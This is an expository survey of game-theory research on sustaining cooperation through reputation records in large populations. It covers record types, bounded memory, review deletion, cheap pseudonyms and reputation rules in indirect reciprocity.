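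With g = ℓ = 0.5, a good label is worth 1.5 more than a bad one in the next match. If the next partner is good, a good player gets 1 and a bad player gets −0.5. If the next partner is bad, a good player gets 1.5 and a bad player gets 0. Cheating a good partner gains 0.5 today and loses 1.5 tomorrow, so a player has no reason to cheat if 1.5δ ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 1/3. A bad player who refuses to make amends also saves 0.5 today and loses 1.5 tomorrow, so the threshold is the same. Punishers need no extra incentive, since they get 1.5 from a bad partner instead of 1. The threshold does not depend on the number of players, and it holds even if most of them are currently bad.

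Other payoffs may require more than one round of amends. Kandori proved a folk theorem for labels of this kind. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome in a sequential equilibrium, however many players there are. Dal Bó explains that Kandori had to restrict the games he considered because players punish only offenders under his norm, so the punishers need an immediate reward. Dal Bó removes the restriction by allowing punishments that also hurt innocent players. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proved a similar theorem for infinite populations, but they used a weaker test of whether players would carry out their threats.

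Labels also deal with habitual defectors. Such a player becomes bad by cheating a good partner and stays bad until they meet another bad player. Meanwhile, good players can defect on them without damaging their own label.

### Recording what both players did

Whoever updates these labels must know what label the partner had. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark and colleagues ask whether simpler records would be enough. They distinguish three types of record by what can affect an update.

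| Type of record | What an update can depend on, besides the player's existing record |
|---|---|
| First-order | The player's own action |
| Second-order | The player's own action and the partner's action |
| Interdependent | Both actions and the partner's record |

Kandori's labels are interdependent. For a second-order version, call a record good if every past match ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two good players cooperate, and everyone defects in all other matches. There are three cases to check:

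- A good player who cheats a good partner gains g today and loses 1 in every later period, so cheating does not pay if g ≤ δ/(1 − δ).
- A good player who meets a bad one expects the partner to defect. Cooperating would cost ℓ and would also spoil the good player's record, because the match would end with only one of them cooperating.
- A bad player will meet defection whatever they do, so cooperating costs ℓ and gains nothing.

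Only the first case restricts δ, which must be at least g/(1 + g). With g = 0.5 this threshold is 1/3 at any population size, the same as for two fixed partners, and no form of enforcement can lower it. Above 1/3 the equilibrium is strict.

The rule is crude because it marks both the cheat and the victim as bad. The damage is limited because a known cheat can't exploit anyone else. If 50 of 1,000 players habitually defect, each spoils one honest player's record, and the remaining 900 keep cooperating with each other. The threshold rises only from 0.333 to 0.357. A rule that considers the partner's label avoids the problem by marking only a player who defects on a good partner. A second-order record can also spare the victim if it counts only defections against cooperators.

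Under that repair, however, a good partner who defects to punish a bad player looks exactly like a cheat if the bad player cooperates to make amends. Clark and colleagues show that this matters when one player can act before the other responds. If a bad player cooperates first, the good partner would spoil their own record by defecting, so they cooperate, and the bad record does its holder no harm. No strict equilibrium can then sustain cooperation with first-order or second-order records, but interdependent records still let the good partner defect without spoiling their own record.

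Mistakes in the records create another problem if a bad record is permanent. Suppose that players live for a random number of periods, with newcomers replacing those who die, and that each match has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly spoiling a player's record. If players live for 100 periods on average, about 91% of them are in good standing at any time, but if they live for 10,000 periods, only 9% are. Clark and colleagues solve this by letting a bad player return to good standing after a certain number of mutual defections, or by dividing time into separate threads as Ellison did. They prove that nearly everyone can then cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma if lives are long and errors are rare.

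### When the record shows only the player's own actions

A first-order record would show that a player defected last week, but not whether the partner deserved it. This is a problem because players must be willing to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors, yet defecting on a defector looks the same on their record as defecting on a cooperator.

Let W be the future payoff that a player gains by having "cooperated" recorded today instead of "defected". Because the record ignores the partner's action, W is the same whatever the partner does. Against a cooperator, cooperating costs g today, so a player does it only if W is at least g. Against a defector, cooperating costs ℓ, so a player is willing to punish only if W is at most ℓ. Both conditions can hold only if

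g ≤ W ≤ ℓ.

If g is greater than ℓ, no value of W works. Anyone who cares enough about their record to cooperate with a cooperator also prefers to cooperate with a defector. In a strict equilibrium, players with a given record therefore either cooperate with everybody or defect on everybody. But then nobody treats a partner with a bad record any worse, so a good record is worth nothing, W is 0 and everyone defects, however patient they are.

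If g equals ℓ, as in the donation game, W must be exactly g. Players are then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever their partner does, so cooperation can be an equilibrium, but never a strict one. The donation game is thus on the boundary between games where g is less than ℓ, in which first-order records can support strict equilibria with cooperation, and games where g exceeds ℓ, in which they can't. This is a reason for caution about the conclusions biologists draw from it, including those about image scoring, which judges people only by whether they helped.

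Clark and colleagues give price competition as an example where g is less than ℓ. Suppose two shops compete for one customer, who buys from the cheaper shop or chooses at random if the prices are equal. The shops have no costs and can charge 10 or 6. If both charge 10, each expects 5. If both charge 6, each expects 3. If one undercuts the other, it gets 6 and its rival gets nothing. In normalised payoffs, g is 0.5 and ℓ is 1.5. When firms choose quantities instead, g is usually greater than ℓ, because expanding output is more profitable when the rival holds back.

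### Players who value their records too much

Even if g is less than ℓ, W can be too high. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, assumed that players see everything their partner has done, but nothing about what that partner's partners did. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, sets out his conditions. Suppose two players cooperate if neither has ever defected, and otherwise both defect. A clean record is then worth δ/(1 − δ), and this lies strictly between g and ℓ if

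g/(1 + g) < δ < ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, δ has to be between 1/3 and 1/2. At δ = 0.9 a clean record is worth 9, so a player would rather lose 1 to a known cheat than have a defection on their own record.

Takahashi uses Ellison's threads to make patient players behave as if they were less patient. With δ = 0.9, any number of threads from 7 to 10 works. For any g less than ℓ, some number of threads works if δ is above g(1 + ℓ)/((1 + g)ℓ), which is 2/3 here. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) point out in *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* that Rosenthal met an extreme form of this problem in 1979. When his players knew only their partner's last action, equilibria without randomising supported cooperation at just one value of the discount factor.

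Takahashi also found a way to support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma, by making players indifferent all the time. Each player's record determines a target V, between 0 and 1, which is both the average payoff that the player can expect from now on and the probability that the next partner cooperates. Everyone starts with V = 1. After each match, the target changes to

V′ = (V − (1 − δ)u)/δ,

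where u is the payoff that the player's action would earn on average against such a partner. Defecting earns more today and lowers the target by just enough to cancel the gain. For example, with g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a player who cheats for the first time will find that the next partner cooperates with a probability of 89%. Since players are indifferent, they are willing to cooperate with exactly the probability that their partner's record calls for. The targets stay between 0 and 1 if δ is at least g/(1 + g) and at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ), whatever the size of the population.

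Players who are always indifferent have no positive reason to follow the plan, or even to look at the record. Awaya (2014) points out that Takahashi's equilibrium breaks down if checking a partner's past lowers a player's payoff at all, and constructs another, in which players also talk to each other, that survives a tiny loss from checking.

Takahashi's players also respond differently to a shock depending on the payoffs. Suppose some of them defect by mistake and the average target falls to 0.9. If g is less than ℓ, cooperation gradually recovers, and if g equals ℓ, it stays at 0.9. If g is greater than ℓ, it declines towards 0, because a pair in which one player cheats the other earns 1 + g − ℓ in total, which is more than 1. Players therefore get more today than their targets imply, so later targets have to fall. With g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, cooperation would drop from 90% to 50%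 in about 40 periods.

### Seeing a few past actions

Habitual defectors undermine both of Takahashi's equilibria. Under the grim rule, anyone who punishes a defector gets a defection on their own record, so later partners defect on them too, and cooperation breaks down much as it does under contagion. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, show that the equilibrium with indifferent players also fails. If some players defect more often than others for reasons of their own, a record helps predict what a partner will do, so players are no longer indifferent.

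Their own model has an infinite population of completely patient players. Each player sees k of a partner's past actions, drawn at random from the partner's whole history. A small share of the population is committed to fixed behaviour, which need not be constant defection. Everyone else responds only to the actions they see.

If g is greater than ℓ, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives, however many actions players see. A partner with several defections on record is likely to defect again, so the gain from defecting against them is closer to ℓ than to g. Because ℓ is smaller, players are more inclined to cooperate with people who have bad records, and someone who always defects does better than someone who sometimes cooperates. If players can also take account of the date and their own past, Heller and Mohlin rule out only full cooperation. They mention that in 2016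 Dilmé found a cooperative equilibrium for g = ℓ that allows for players who never cooperate.

If g is less than ℓ and players see at least two past actions of a partner, nearly everyone can cooperate. Players cooperate with a partner who has no visible defections, defect on one with two or more, and defect with some probability q on one with exactly one. On average, k later partners will see an extra defection. Each will then defect with probability q, and the player, who is cooperating, loses 1 + ℓ when that happens. q is set so that the total expected loss, kq(1 + ℓ), equals the gain from defecting on a partner with one visible defection. This gain is between g and ℓ, since such a partner may or may not defect.

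Suppose, for example, that g = 0.5, ℓ = 1 and k = 2, and that the committed players choose their actions by tossing a coin. Then q is about 0.15 and the loss from an extra defection is about 0.59. This loss is more than the 0.5 that a player could gain by cheating a partner with no visible defections, but less than the 0.75 that a player gains on average by defecting on a partner with two visible defections, who is almost certainly a coin-tosser.

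This equilibrium can tolerate habitual defectors because each defection provokes only kq others in punishment. Since kq is always less than ℓ/(1 + ℓ), and therefore less than 1, the punishments die out. With k = 1, the equilibrium also requires g ≤ 1. A player who always defects still meets cooperation in a share 1 − q of matches and earns 1 + g each time, so constant defection is too attractive if g is large.

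Giving players more information can make cooperation harder. Suppose they can see only whether a past match ended in mutual cooperation or in some kind of conflict. A conflict then appears in the victim's history too, so each defection provokes retaliation against two people. To deter cheating, at least g/(1 + ℓ) later partners must retaliate against the cheat, and as many will retaliate against the victim. Conflicts multiply unless 2g/(1 + ℓ) is less than 1, or

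g < (1 + ℓ)/2.

The same limit on g applies if players see what both sides did in each sampled match. Above this limit, deterrence requires so much retaliation that most defections against cooperators come from ordinary players who are punishing someone. Such a defection is then a weaker warning than a defection against another defector, and players no longer have the right incentives to punish it. For example, with g = 1.5 and ℓ = 1.8, players can sustain cooperation if they see only their partner's actions, but not if they see both sides' actions. With g = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.5, they can sustain it if they see both sides' actions, but not if they see only their partner's.

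Heller and Mohlin find that players can sustain cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma if they see how their partner treated cooperators but not how the partner treated defectors. Punishing a defector then doesn't appear on a player's record, so the record can encourage players to cooperate with cooperators without discouraging them from punishing defectors.

### Players who cooperate with everyone

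Clark and colleagues consider first-order records that sometimes contain errors. They look for strict equilibria that are coordination-proof, meaning that two partners never defect on each other if cooperating would be an equilibrium for that match and better for both. This excludes equilibria that would break down if partners could agree to cooperate.

When g is less than ℓ, players in such an equilibrium are of three kinds at any given time, depending on their records. Defectors defect on everyone. "Preciprocators" do whatever they expect their partner to do. "Supercooperators" cooperate with everyone, even partners they know will defect.

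Without supercooperators, a punished player expects the partner to defect and defects too, so each punishment lowers the player's payoff by 1 instead of 1 + ℓ. To offset a gain of g, a recorded defection must therefore turn about g later matches from mutual cooperation into mutual defection. In each of these matches, the partner's defection is also recorded. If g is 1 or more, every defection leads to at least one more, and even rare errors eventually destroy cooperation.

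Supercooperators slow this down because they don't defect on defectors and so don't add new defections to their own records. But they are also easy victims. If they make up a share s of the population, someone who defects for life earns s(1 + g) per period. This has to be less than 1, so s must be below 1/(1 + g), or 40% if g = 1.5. If the preciprocators make up a share r, the condition for them to cooperate with each other is

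r + s(ℓ − g) > g.

For g = 1.5, even the most favourable mixture, with s just under 40% and everyone else a preciprocator, satisfies this only if ℓ is above 3.75, which is g + g². Clark and colleagues prove that nearly everyone can cooperate, if lives are long and errors are rare, whenever g < ℓ and either g < 1 or ℓ > g + g². In all other cases nobody cooperates. The shops that can charge 10 or 6 meet the condition. If the lower price is 8, g is 3 and ℓ is 4, so they no longer meet it.

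In the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues construct for large g, selfish players who have used up all their permitted defections cooperate even with known defectors, because one more defection would make them outcasts for life. Players with fewer defections have less to fear, so they still punish defectors. The equilibrium shows what is possible, but a community would have trouble discovering it, since players have to start life as defectors before they become preciprocators.

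The table sets out the payoff conditions under which each kind of information can support cooperation.

| What players see about a partner | Cooperation is possible if | Result due to |
|---|---|---|
| A label that takes the partner's label into account | Any g and ℓ | Kandori |
| Both players' actions in every past match | Any g and ℓ | Clark and colleagues |
| All the partner's own actions, no errors, strict equilibrium | g < ℓ | Takahashi |
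| All the partner's own actions, players always indifferent | Any g and ℓ | Takahashi |
| All the partner's own actions, some errors, strict and coordination-proof | g < ℓ, and either g < 1 or ℓ > g + g² | Clark and colleagues |
| Two or more of the partner's own actions, a few committed players | g < ℓ | Heller and Mohlin |
| Both players' actions in two or more past matches, a few committed players | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 | Heller and Mohlin |

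Players in Heller and Mohlin's model can't rely on records of both players' actions as generally as players in Clark and colleagues' model can. Heller and Mohlin's players see only a sample of their partner's past, and they don't consider their own record when deciding what to do.

### Walking away

In the prisoner's dilemma, players can punish a partner only by defecting, which is what the community wants to prevent. The problem with first-order records disappears if players can instead punish a partner by refusing to deal with them.

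Suppose that either player can walk away, which gives both of them 0, and that the record shows only whether a player has ever defected. Good players cooperate with each other and walk away from anyone else. A cheat gains g today and then finds no partners, so the threshold for δ is again g/(1 + g). A good player who meets a cheat gets 0 by walking away and keeps a clean record. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a good partner, because that would mean getting 0 instead of 1. The record therefore doesn't need to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, and the size of ℓ no longer matters. (For a strict equilibrium, both players must also do slightly better when they agree to part than when only one of them walks away.)

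When new partners can see a cheat's record, the freedom to leave protects everyone else. Earlier, it helped cheats, who could move on to partners who knew nothing about them.

Clark and colleagues call walking away an unprofitable punishment, one that hurts the target but nobody would want to use on a cooperator. They also describe a version for when g is less than ℓ, in which a player defects and visibly gives up an amount between g and ℓ. Doing this to a cooperator would bring a net loss, but doing it to a defector is still better than cooperating, so a record of the sacrifice identifies a genuine punisher.

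In a debate about human evolution, Boyd and colleagues, and later Bowles and Gintis, argued that self-interest alone can't explain how people enforce cooperation, partly because it is hard to tell a deserved punishment from an offence. Baumard and Guala replied that people mostly avoid cheats and seldom punish them actively. Clark and colleagues' results give some support to both sides, because telling punishment from offence is a serious problem in the plain prisoner's dilemma, but the problem disappears once people can avoid each other.

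First-order records are also enough when only one side can cheat. A buyer who refuses to deal with a disreputable seller does nothing that could be mistaken for cheating. eBay's records can therefore work well for policing sellers even though they leave out how earlier buyers behaved. They would be much less suitable for a community in which both partners could cheat and neither could refuse to deal.

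### Noise and small stakes

Most of these results assume that errors are very rare. In practice, joint projects often fail even when both partners do their best. Fudenberg and Wolitzky study an infinite population in which a match succeeds with probability p if both players cooperate and always fails otherwise. Players see a partner's past successes and failures, but not who was to blame.

The best coordination-proof arrangement is a tolerant form of contagion. Players start in good standing and cooperate with anyone else in good standing. After a failure, a random draw determines whether a player keeps that standing or loses it for life. Fudenberg and Wolitzky suggest thinking of the draw as whether a failure becomes a dispute that people remember.

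To see how much cooperation this allows, start with two fixed partners who use the same kind of tolerant punishment. Cheating gains g and raises the chance of failure by p, so a failure has to cost a player g/p on average. Honest partners fail in a share 1 − p of periods, so even if they are very patient the most that each can earn per period is

1 − (1 − p)g/p.

In the community, let μ be the share of players in good standing. A player in good standing earns μ per period, but also fails whenever the partner is in bad standing, so the chance of failure is 1 − pμ. A newcomer's average lifetime payoff is therefore μ − (1 − pμ)g/p. It must also equal μ², the share of matches in which both players are in good standing. Setting these equal and taking the larger solution gives

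μ = (1 + g)/2 + √( ((1 + g)/2)² − g/p ).

The table shows average payoffs when p = 0.95, so that one honest match in twenty fails. Full cooperation without noise would give 1.

| g | Two fixed partners | Community | Community in which players can walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| 0.3 | 0.984 | 0.954 | 0.969 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.884 | 0.948 |
| 0.6 | 0.968 | 0.795 | 0.938 |
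| 0.7 | 0.963 | 0 | 0.928 |

Fixed partners do better in every row, and their advantage grows with g. In a community, a project that fails through bad luck harms the partners and then those who meet them later, because a match with a player in bad standing counts as a failure for both. Once g exceeds about 0.63, the square root has no real value and cooperation is impossible, however long players live. More noise lowers this limit, which would be 1 without noise.

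Wider dealings may still be worthwhile if they are more productive. If specialisation made every match in the community worth 10% more, the community would do better than fixed partners for g up to just under 0.5. Fudenberg and Wolitzky assume that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation as stakes rise, as it does in Ali and Miller's example, and conclude that communities are best suited to low-stakes dealings. They say they know of no direct evidence for the assumption, but it would fit the observation that people get advice and job recommendations from acquaintances and keep riskier ventures for partners they know well.

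Walking away prevents most of the damage, because an avoided match does not count as a failure. The share of players in good standing can then be as high as the payoff of two fixed partners. The community's payoff is the square of this share, because both players in a match must be in good standing. At g = 0.7, where cooperation would otherwise be impossible, the community's payoff is 0.928.

The gap between communities and fixed partners depends on excluding equilibria that are not coordination-proof. Suppose that players in bad standing cooperate with everyone except each other, and can regain good standing through a success. Innocent players then no longer suffer for their partners' failures, and if g is small enough, the community does as well as fixed partners. But when two players in bad standing meet, both would prefer to cooperate, and cooperating would be an equilibrium for that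 match, so the arrangement works only if they never agree to do so. Fudenberg and Wolitzky leave open the possibility that records that also describe a partner's earlier partners might limit the damage without this weakness.

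## How long records last and who can erase them

Many records don't last forever. Credit bureaus, for example, often have to delete defaults after a fixed number of years, so that one default doesn't ruin a borrower's credit for life. People also escape bad records by persuading a critic to withdraw a complaint or by opening a new account. Both deletion and escape change the incentives that records create.

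### Defaults that are about to expire

*Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies a large market in which no lender meets the same borrower twice. The lender decides whether to make a loan. The borrower then repays or keeps the money, although a few projects fail and make repayment impossible. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to each side. If the borrower keeps the money, the borrower gets 1 + g and the lender loses ℓ. Without a loan, both get 0. Each lender sees the outcomes of the borrower's last T periods.

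The obvious rule is to refuse a loan to anyone with a visible default. A borrower who defaults then gains g and loses T periods of credit, worth δ + δ² + … + δ^T. With g = 2 and δ = 0.9, three periods of credit are worth 2.44, so losing them is enough to deter default, but two periods are worth only 1.71.

When T = 3, tomorrow's lender will not see a default from three periods ago, whatever happens today. A borrower whose only default was that long ago therefore has the same reason to repay as someone with a clean record, and lending to this person is just as safe. Lenders will make the loan, so exclusion lasts only two periods instead of three. That is too short to deter default, so lending collapses.

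A longer record doesn't help. If lenders ignore the oldest outcome they can see, the next-oldest outcome will be irrelevant to tomorrow's lender, so today's lender can ignore it too. The same argument applies to each more recent outcome in turn, until lenders ignore the whole record. Borrowers then have no reason to repay, so nobody lends.

This argument could fail if a borrower were exactly indifferent between repaying and defaulting. The borrower could then repay if the oldest visible outcome was good and default if it was bad, so lenders would be right to care about an old default. Bhaskar and Thomas exclude such behaviour by requiring equilibria to be purifiable, meaning that they must survive when each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons. A nearly indifferent borrower would then respond to these small variations, such as an unusually inconvenient repayment, rather than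 to an outcome that no longer affected anyone's future. The requirement seems reasonable for a large market, where lenders could hardly rely on indifferent borrowers to choose whichever action made the credit rules work.

Bhaskar and Thomas find that lending can survive if lenders see less. Suppose they learn only whether the borrower has defaulted at all in the last three periods. Lenders can no longer pick out the borrowers who are about to regain a clean record. With g = 2 and δ = 0.9, borrowers with a visible default would respond to an unexpected loan as follows:

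| Time since default | Future credit lost by defaulting again | What the borrower would do |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 0.73 | Default |
| Two periods | 1.54 | Default |
| Three periods | 2.44 | Repay |

A recent defaulter faces exclusion anyway and so has little to lose by defaulting again. If lenders refuse all three groups, the groups are equal in size, and a loan to one of these borrowers has a two-thirds chance of default. Lenders are better off refusing if ℓ is more than 0.5.

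If lenders lose less from a default, they may be tempted to lend to these borrowers. Bhaskar and Thomas show that lenders can then make such loans occasionally. Recent defaulters tend to default again and so stay in the pool longer, which makes the pool riskier and discourages further lending. These equilibria are also more efficient because fewer borrowers go without credit.

### Deleting bad reviews

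Expiry removes good and bad outcomes alike, whereas people who control their own records will remove only the damaging ones. Pei's example is restaurants that bribe customers to delete negative Yelp reviews. In his model, each action in a prisoner's dilemma generates a signal, such as a review. Players can delete any of their own signals before meeting the next partner. The partner sees the remaining signals but does not know the player's age or how many signals were deleted.

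Whatever a player's record is today, a player who can delete signals can defect, delete the resulting signal and show the same record tomorrow. The player's prospects therefore never get worse. The community can encourage cooperation only by promising a better record, and there is a limit to how much better off the player can become.

To see how tight this limit is, write δ as βγ, where β measures patience and γ is the chance of surviving to the next period. Measure prospects as an average payoff per period, which must lie between 0 and 1 + g. Cooperating costs at least c today, where c is the smaller of g and ℓ. It must therefore raise your prospects by at least c(1 − δ)/δ. Since these increases can't add up to more than 1 + g, the expected number of times that you cooperate is at most

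((1 + g)/c) · δ/(1 − δ).

With g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and β = 0.95, this is at most 76 periods, even for a player who lives for a million periods. The table shows what Pei's bound implies for the average share of actions that are cooperative.

| Average lifespan | Upper limit on cooperation |
|---|---|
| 20 periods | 85% |
| 100 periods | 47% |
| 1,000 periods | 7% |
| 10,000 periods | 0.8% |

Very long-lived players therefore almost always defect. Longer life and greater patience both raise δ. Patience makes future rewards more valuable, but a long life also means that most players have already received their rewards and have nothing more to gain from cooperating. A higher β raises the limits in the table, though in this example no combination of patience and lifespan allows more than about 98% cooperation.

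### Juniors and seniors

These are only upper limits, and Pei also asks whether any cooperation is possible. He considers purifiable equilibria with first-order records. If g is greater than ℓ, players with intermediate lifespans can cooperate some of the time in the following way:

- Juniors have never cooperated. They cooperate with seniors, and cooperate with other juniors with some probability q.
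- Seniors have cooperated at least once. They defect on everyone.

A junior who cooperates becomes a senior and can then exploit juniors for life. Seniors keep this position even if they defect, so they have no reason to cooperate again.

For example, take g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and β = 0.95, with players who live for five periods on average. In equilibrium, about 23% of players are juniors and q is about 0.30. A senior can expect a payoff of 0.46 per period and a junior 0.25. This difference is just enough to make juniors indifferent about cooperating with each other. They strictly prefer to cooperate with seniors, who defect against them, because cooperating with a defector lowers a junior's immediate payoff by only ℓ, which is less than the reduction from cooperating with someone who might cooperate too.

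Each player cooperates at most once, so only about 19% of actions are cooperative. If lives are too short, becoming a senior is not worthwhile. If they are too long, nearly everyone is already a senior and there are too few juniors to exploit. In this example, the arrangement works for average lifespans between about 1.3 and 57 periods.

When players can't delete signals, having g less than ℓ helps first-order records support cooperation, because players must be willing to punish defectors. With deletion, the opposite condition helps, because the players with the best prospects always defect and others can reward them only by cooperating with known defectors. If g is no greater than ℓ, this means giving up at least as much payoff as cooperating with anyone else. Nobody will then treat the most successful players better than the rest, and Pei proves that no purifiable equilibrium has any cooperation.

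The result reverses again if players can add signals but not delete them, as when a firm buys favourable reviews. A player's prospects can then never improve over time, because the player can produce tomorrow's record today by adding signals. If signals are noisy, so that even cooperative players sometimes receive bad ones, very long-lived players again almost always defect. With intermediate lifespans, some cooperation is possible when g is less than ℓ. But if signals were perfectly accurate, adding good signals would do no harm, because a defection would remain visible and everyone could refuse to cooperate with the defector.

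### What a platform can do about deletion

Deletion protects a player only if the resulting record looks the same as before. A site could prevent this by showing how many customers each restaurant had served, including those without a review, or by showing only reviews from the last six months. With the six-month limit, a restaurant that deleted every new review would eventually have none. That could hurt its prospects, so it would have to keep earning good reviews. Pei points out that showing only the latest K reviews would not work, because a restaurant could keep its favourite K reviews indefinitely by deleting all later ones.

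This argument for limited memory differs from Bhaskar and Thomas's. Their lenders need to see less about when a default occurred, whereas Pei's customers need to know whether good reviews are recent. Hiding all dates on a platform might make it easier to exclude defaulters, but it might also make it easier for sellers to rely on old good reviews.

Deleting whole records at random is less promising. Pei considers a platform that resets a share of players each period. A reset player starts again as a newcomer, so resets work like shorter lifespans. They may prevent cooperation from collapsing completely, but they can't bring it close to 100%. Making deletion unreliable doesn't help much either. When lives are very long, cooperation remains low if players can still delete signals often enough.

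### Starting again under a new name

Someone who can't remove individual complaints may still be able to abandon the whole record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder to gain sympathy in an online support group, then joined other groups with new stories after members found her out. Such people can do this indefinitely if groups welcome newcomers, but distrusting newcomers also hurts the honest ones.

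Their model is a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1, in which everyone can see the complete history of every name. A share α of players leave after each period and newcomers replace them. Players do not otherwise discount the future, so the effective δ is 1 − α. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous period by defecting on them. But a cheater can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer if new names are free.

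If nobody made mistakes, cheaters would gain nothing by changing names, because any cheating would lead everyone to defect. But as with contagion, a single mistake would end all cooperation, and amnesties don't help in a large population.

The alternative is to impose dues on newcomers, meaning that a newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects with probability q. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two established players in good standing. A newcomer who cooperates as required becomes established in the next period.

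In a large population with very rare mistakes, we can work out how high the dues must be. A cheater gains 1 today. If the cheater stays in the game, which has probability 1 − α, starting again has two costs in the next period. With probability 1 − α the new partner is established and takes dues, which cost the cheater 2q. With probability α the partner is a newcomer, from whom the cheater could have collected an extra q as an established player. Cheating therefore does not pay if

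1 ≤ (1 − α)(2 − α)q.

When players stay for ten periods on average (α = 0.1), q has to be about 0.58. Dues lower a newcomer's payoff by 2 and raise the established player's by only 1, so each transfer reduces their combined payoff by 1. The average payoff per period is 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.947 in this example.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do noticeably better when mistakes are rare but the population is large enough for many to occur. Imposing dues only after a period in which somebody cheated, to spare honest newcomers, would hardly deter anyone, since one more defection makes little difference among many accidental ones. Established players must therefore be better off than newcomers on average. Transferring payoffs from newcomers to established players achieves this with the least loss, since the waiting periods used in partnerships make both sides worse off.

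The cap on payoffs is below 1 at any exit rate, but it approaches 1 as players live longer. At α = 0.01 it is 0.995, because each player loses only about half a period's worth of cooperation over a lifetime. Long lives are much more damaging in Pei's model, where players can delete bad signals and keep the good ones. By contrast, players who change names also give up their good reputation, so an established player always has something to lose.

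Dues exist in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and traders of *Magic* cards who expect a newcomer to send cards first. Dues are also needed outside repeated games between rational players. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* finds that discriminating players can defeat those who keep changing names only by seldom cooperating with strangers, which lowers welfare.

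An entry fee could replace dues without wasting anything, since the money could go back to the players. It works badly if money matters much more to some people than to others. With α = 0.1, a fee must feel like a loss of at least 1.11 to deter a cheater. If money matters 100 times as much to the poor as to the rich, a fee just large enough to deter the rich would feel like a loss of 111 to the poor. A lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10, so the poor would stay out.

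Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary would check the person's real identity and certify the pseudonym using a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets the intermediary sign it without seeing it. Players could refuse to trust anyone who lacked a certificate. Honest newcomers would then not have to accept worse treatment at first, and cheaters could not start again under a new name. This protects privacy, but someone must still verify real identities and stop people from borrowing other people's. A wider community makes it harder for cheaters to escape their records, but it also links more of each person's activities.

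### One bit for one later partner

*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a game with almost no memory. Each person plays twice, once when young against an old partner and once when old against a young one. A young player who defects on a cooperator acquires a stigma, which only the next partner sees.

A share π of people are honest. They cooperate with anyone who has a clean record and defect against anyone with a stigma. The others are strategic. They get the usual payoff of 1 + g from cheating a cooperator, but the loss from being cheated varies across people and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Strategic players may cooperate when young to keep a clean record, but they always defect when old because they have no future in the game.

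Suppose first that every strategic young player cooperates with old players who have clean records. A young player who cheats an honest partner gains g today but loses 1 + g tomorrow, so cooperating is better by 1. A young player who cooperates with an old strategic partner loses up to 1 and gains nothing, since defecting on a defector leaves no stigma. Even players who would lose the full 1 are willing to cooperate if π ≥ 1/2.

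Now suppose no strategic young player cooperates. A clean record then brings cooperation only from honest players, so it is worth (1 + g)π. A strategic young player does at least as well by cheating if this is no more than g, that is, if π ≤ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.5, strategic young players all defect if at most a third of people are honest, and all cooperate if at least half are. Between these shares, only those with small enough losses cooperate. With g = 2, either outcome is possible when the honest share π is between 1/2 and 2/3, depending on what players expect. If 55% of people are honest, all strategic young players can end up cooperating once they expect more than about 45% of their group to do so. If 60% are honest, this threshold falls to 24%, so universal cooperation by the young is easier to reach when more people are honest.

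A one-bit record is enough in Li and Lukyanov's model, although lenders in Bhaskar and Thomas's model could not sustain even a one-period exclusion. Bhaskar and Thomas's borrower has a future and will behave well once the default has expired. A stigmatized player in Li and Lukyanov's model is always strategic and about to defect in a final match, so the young partner gains by defecting too and needs no further incentive to punish.

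But such a short memory can't make strategic players cooperate when old. If nobody is honest, every old player therefore defects, so the young never meet anyone worth cooperating with and defect too. Forgiveness also weakens the incentive to cooperate. With g = 0.5 and 60% honest people, the young can all cooperate only if the chance that a stigma disappears before the next match is at most 22%. If every stigma disappears, all strategic players defect.

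## How reputations are judged, and what happens when observers disagree

In the models so far, everyone who saw a person's record or stigma saw the same thing. Evolutionary biologists ask which rule a community should use to assign good and bad reputations, and what happens when its members disagree about who deserves them. They mostly use a one-sided version of the donation game, in which a donor can pay c to give a recipient b. Observers then judge the donor good or bad. Cooperation is evolutionarily stable if, when everyone else follows the same rule, a rare player who acts differently earns less than they do.

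### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model used image scoring, the simplest rule. Donors get a good image if they help and a bad one if they refuse, and players help only those with a good image. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists, including Leimar and Hammerstein, found that cooperation under this rule does not survive occasional errors. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, explain that anyone who refuses to help a person with a bad image gets a bad image too, so bad images spread until nobody has a good one.

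Players also have the wrong incentives. A reputation lasts until its owner next acts as a donor, and on average the owner is a recipient once before then, so a good reputation is worth b. Image scores are first-order records, so a donor who helps gives up c and earns this reward whoever the recipient is. Players therefore do best by helping everyone, even known defectors.

Observers can avoid it by forgiving a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which is two-thirds if b = 3 and c = 1. The gain from helping then equals its cost. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, call such rules equalizers because every way of behaving earns the same payoff, which means other strategies can drift in.

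### Standing and the leading eight

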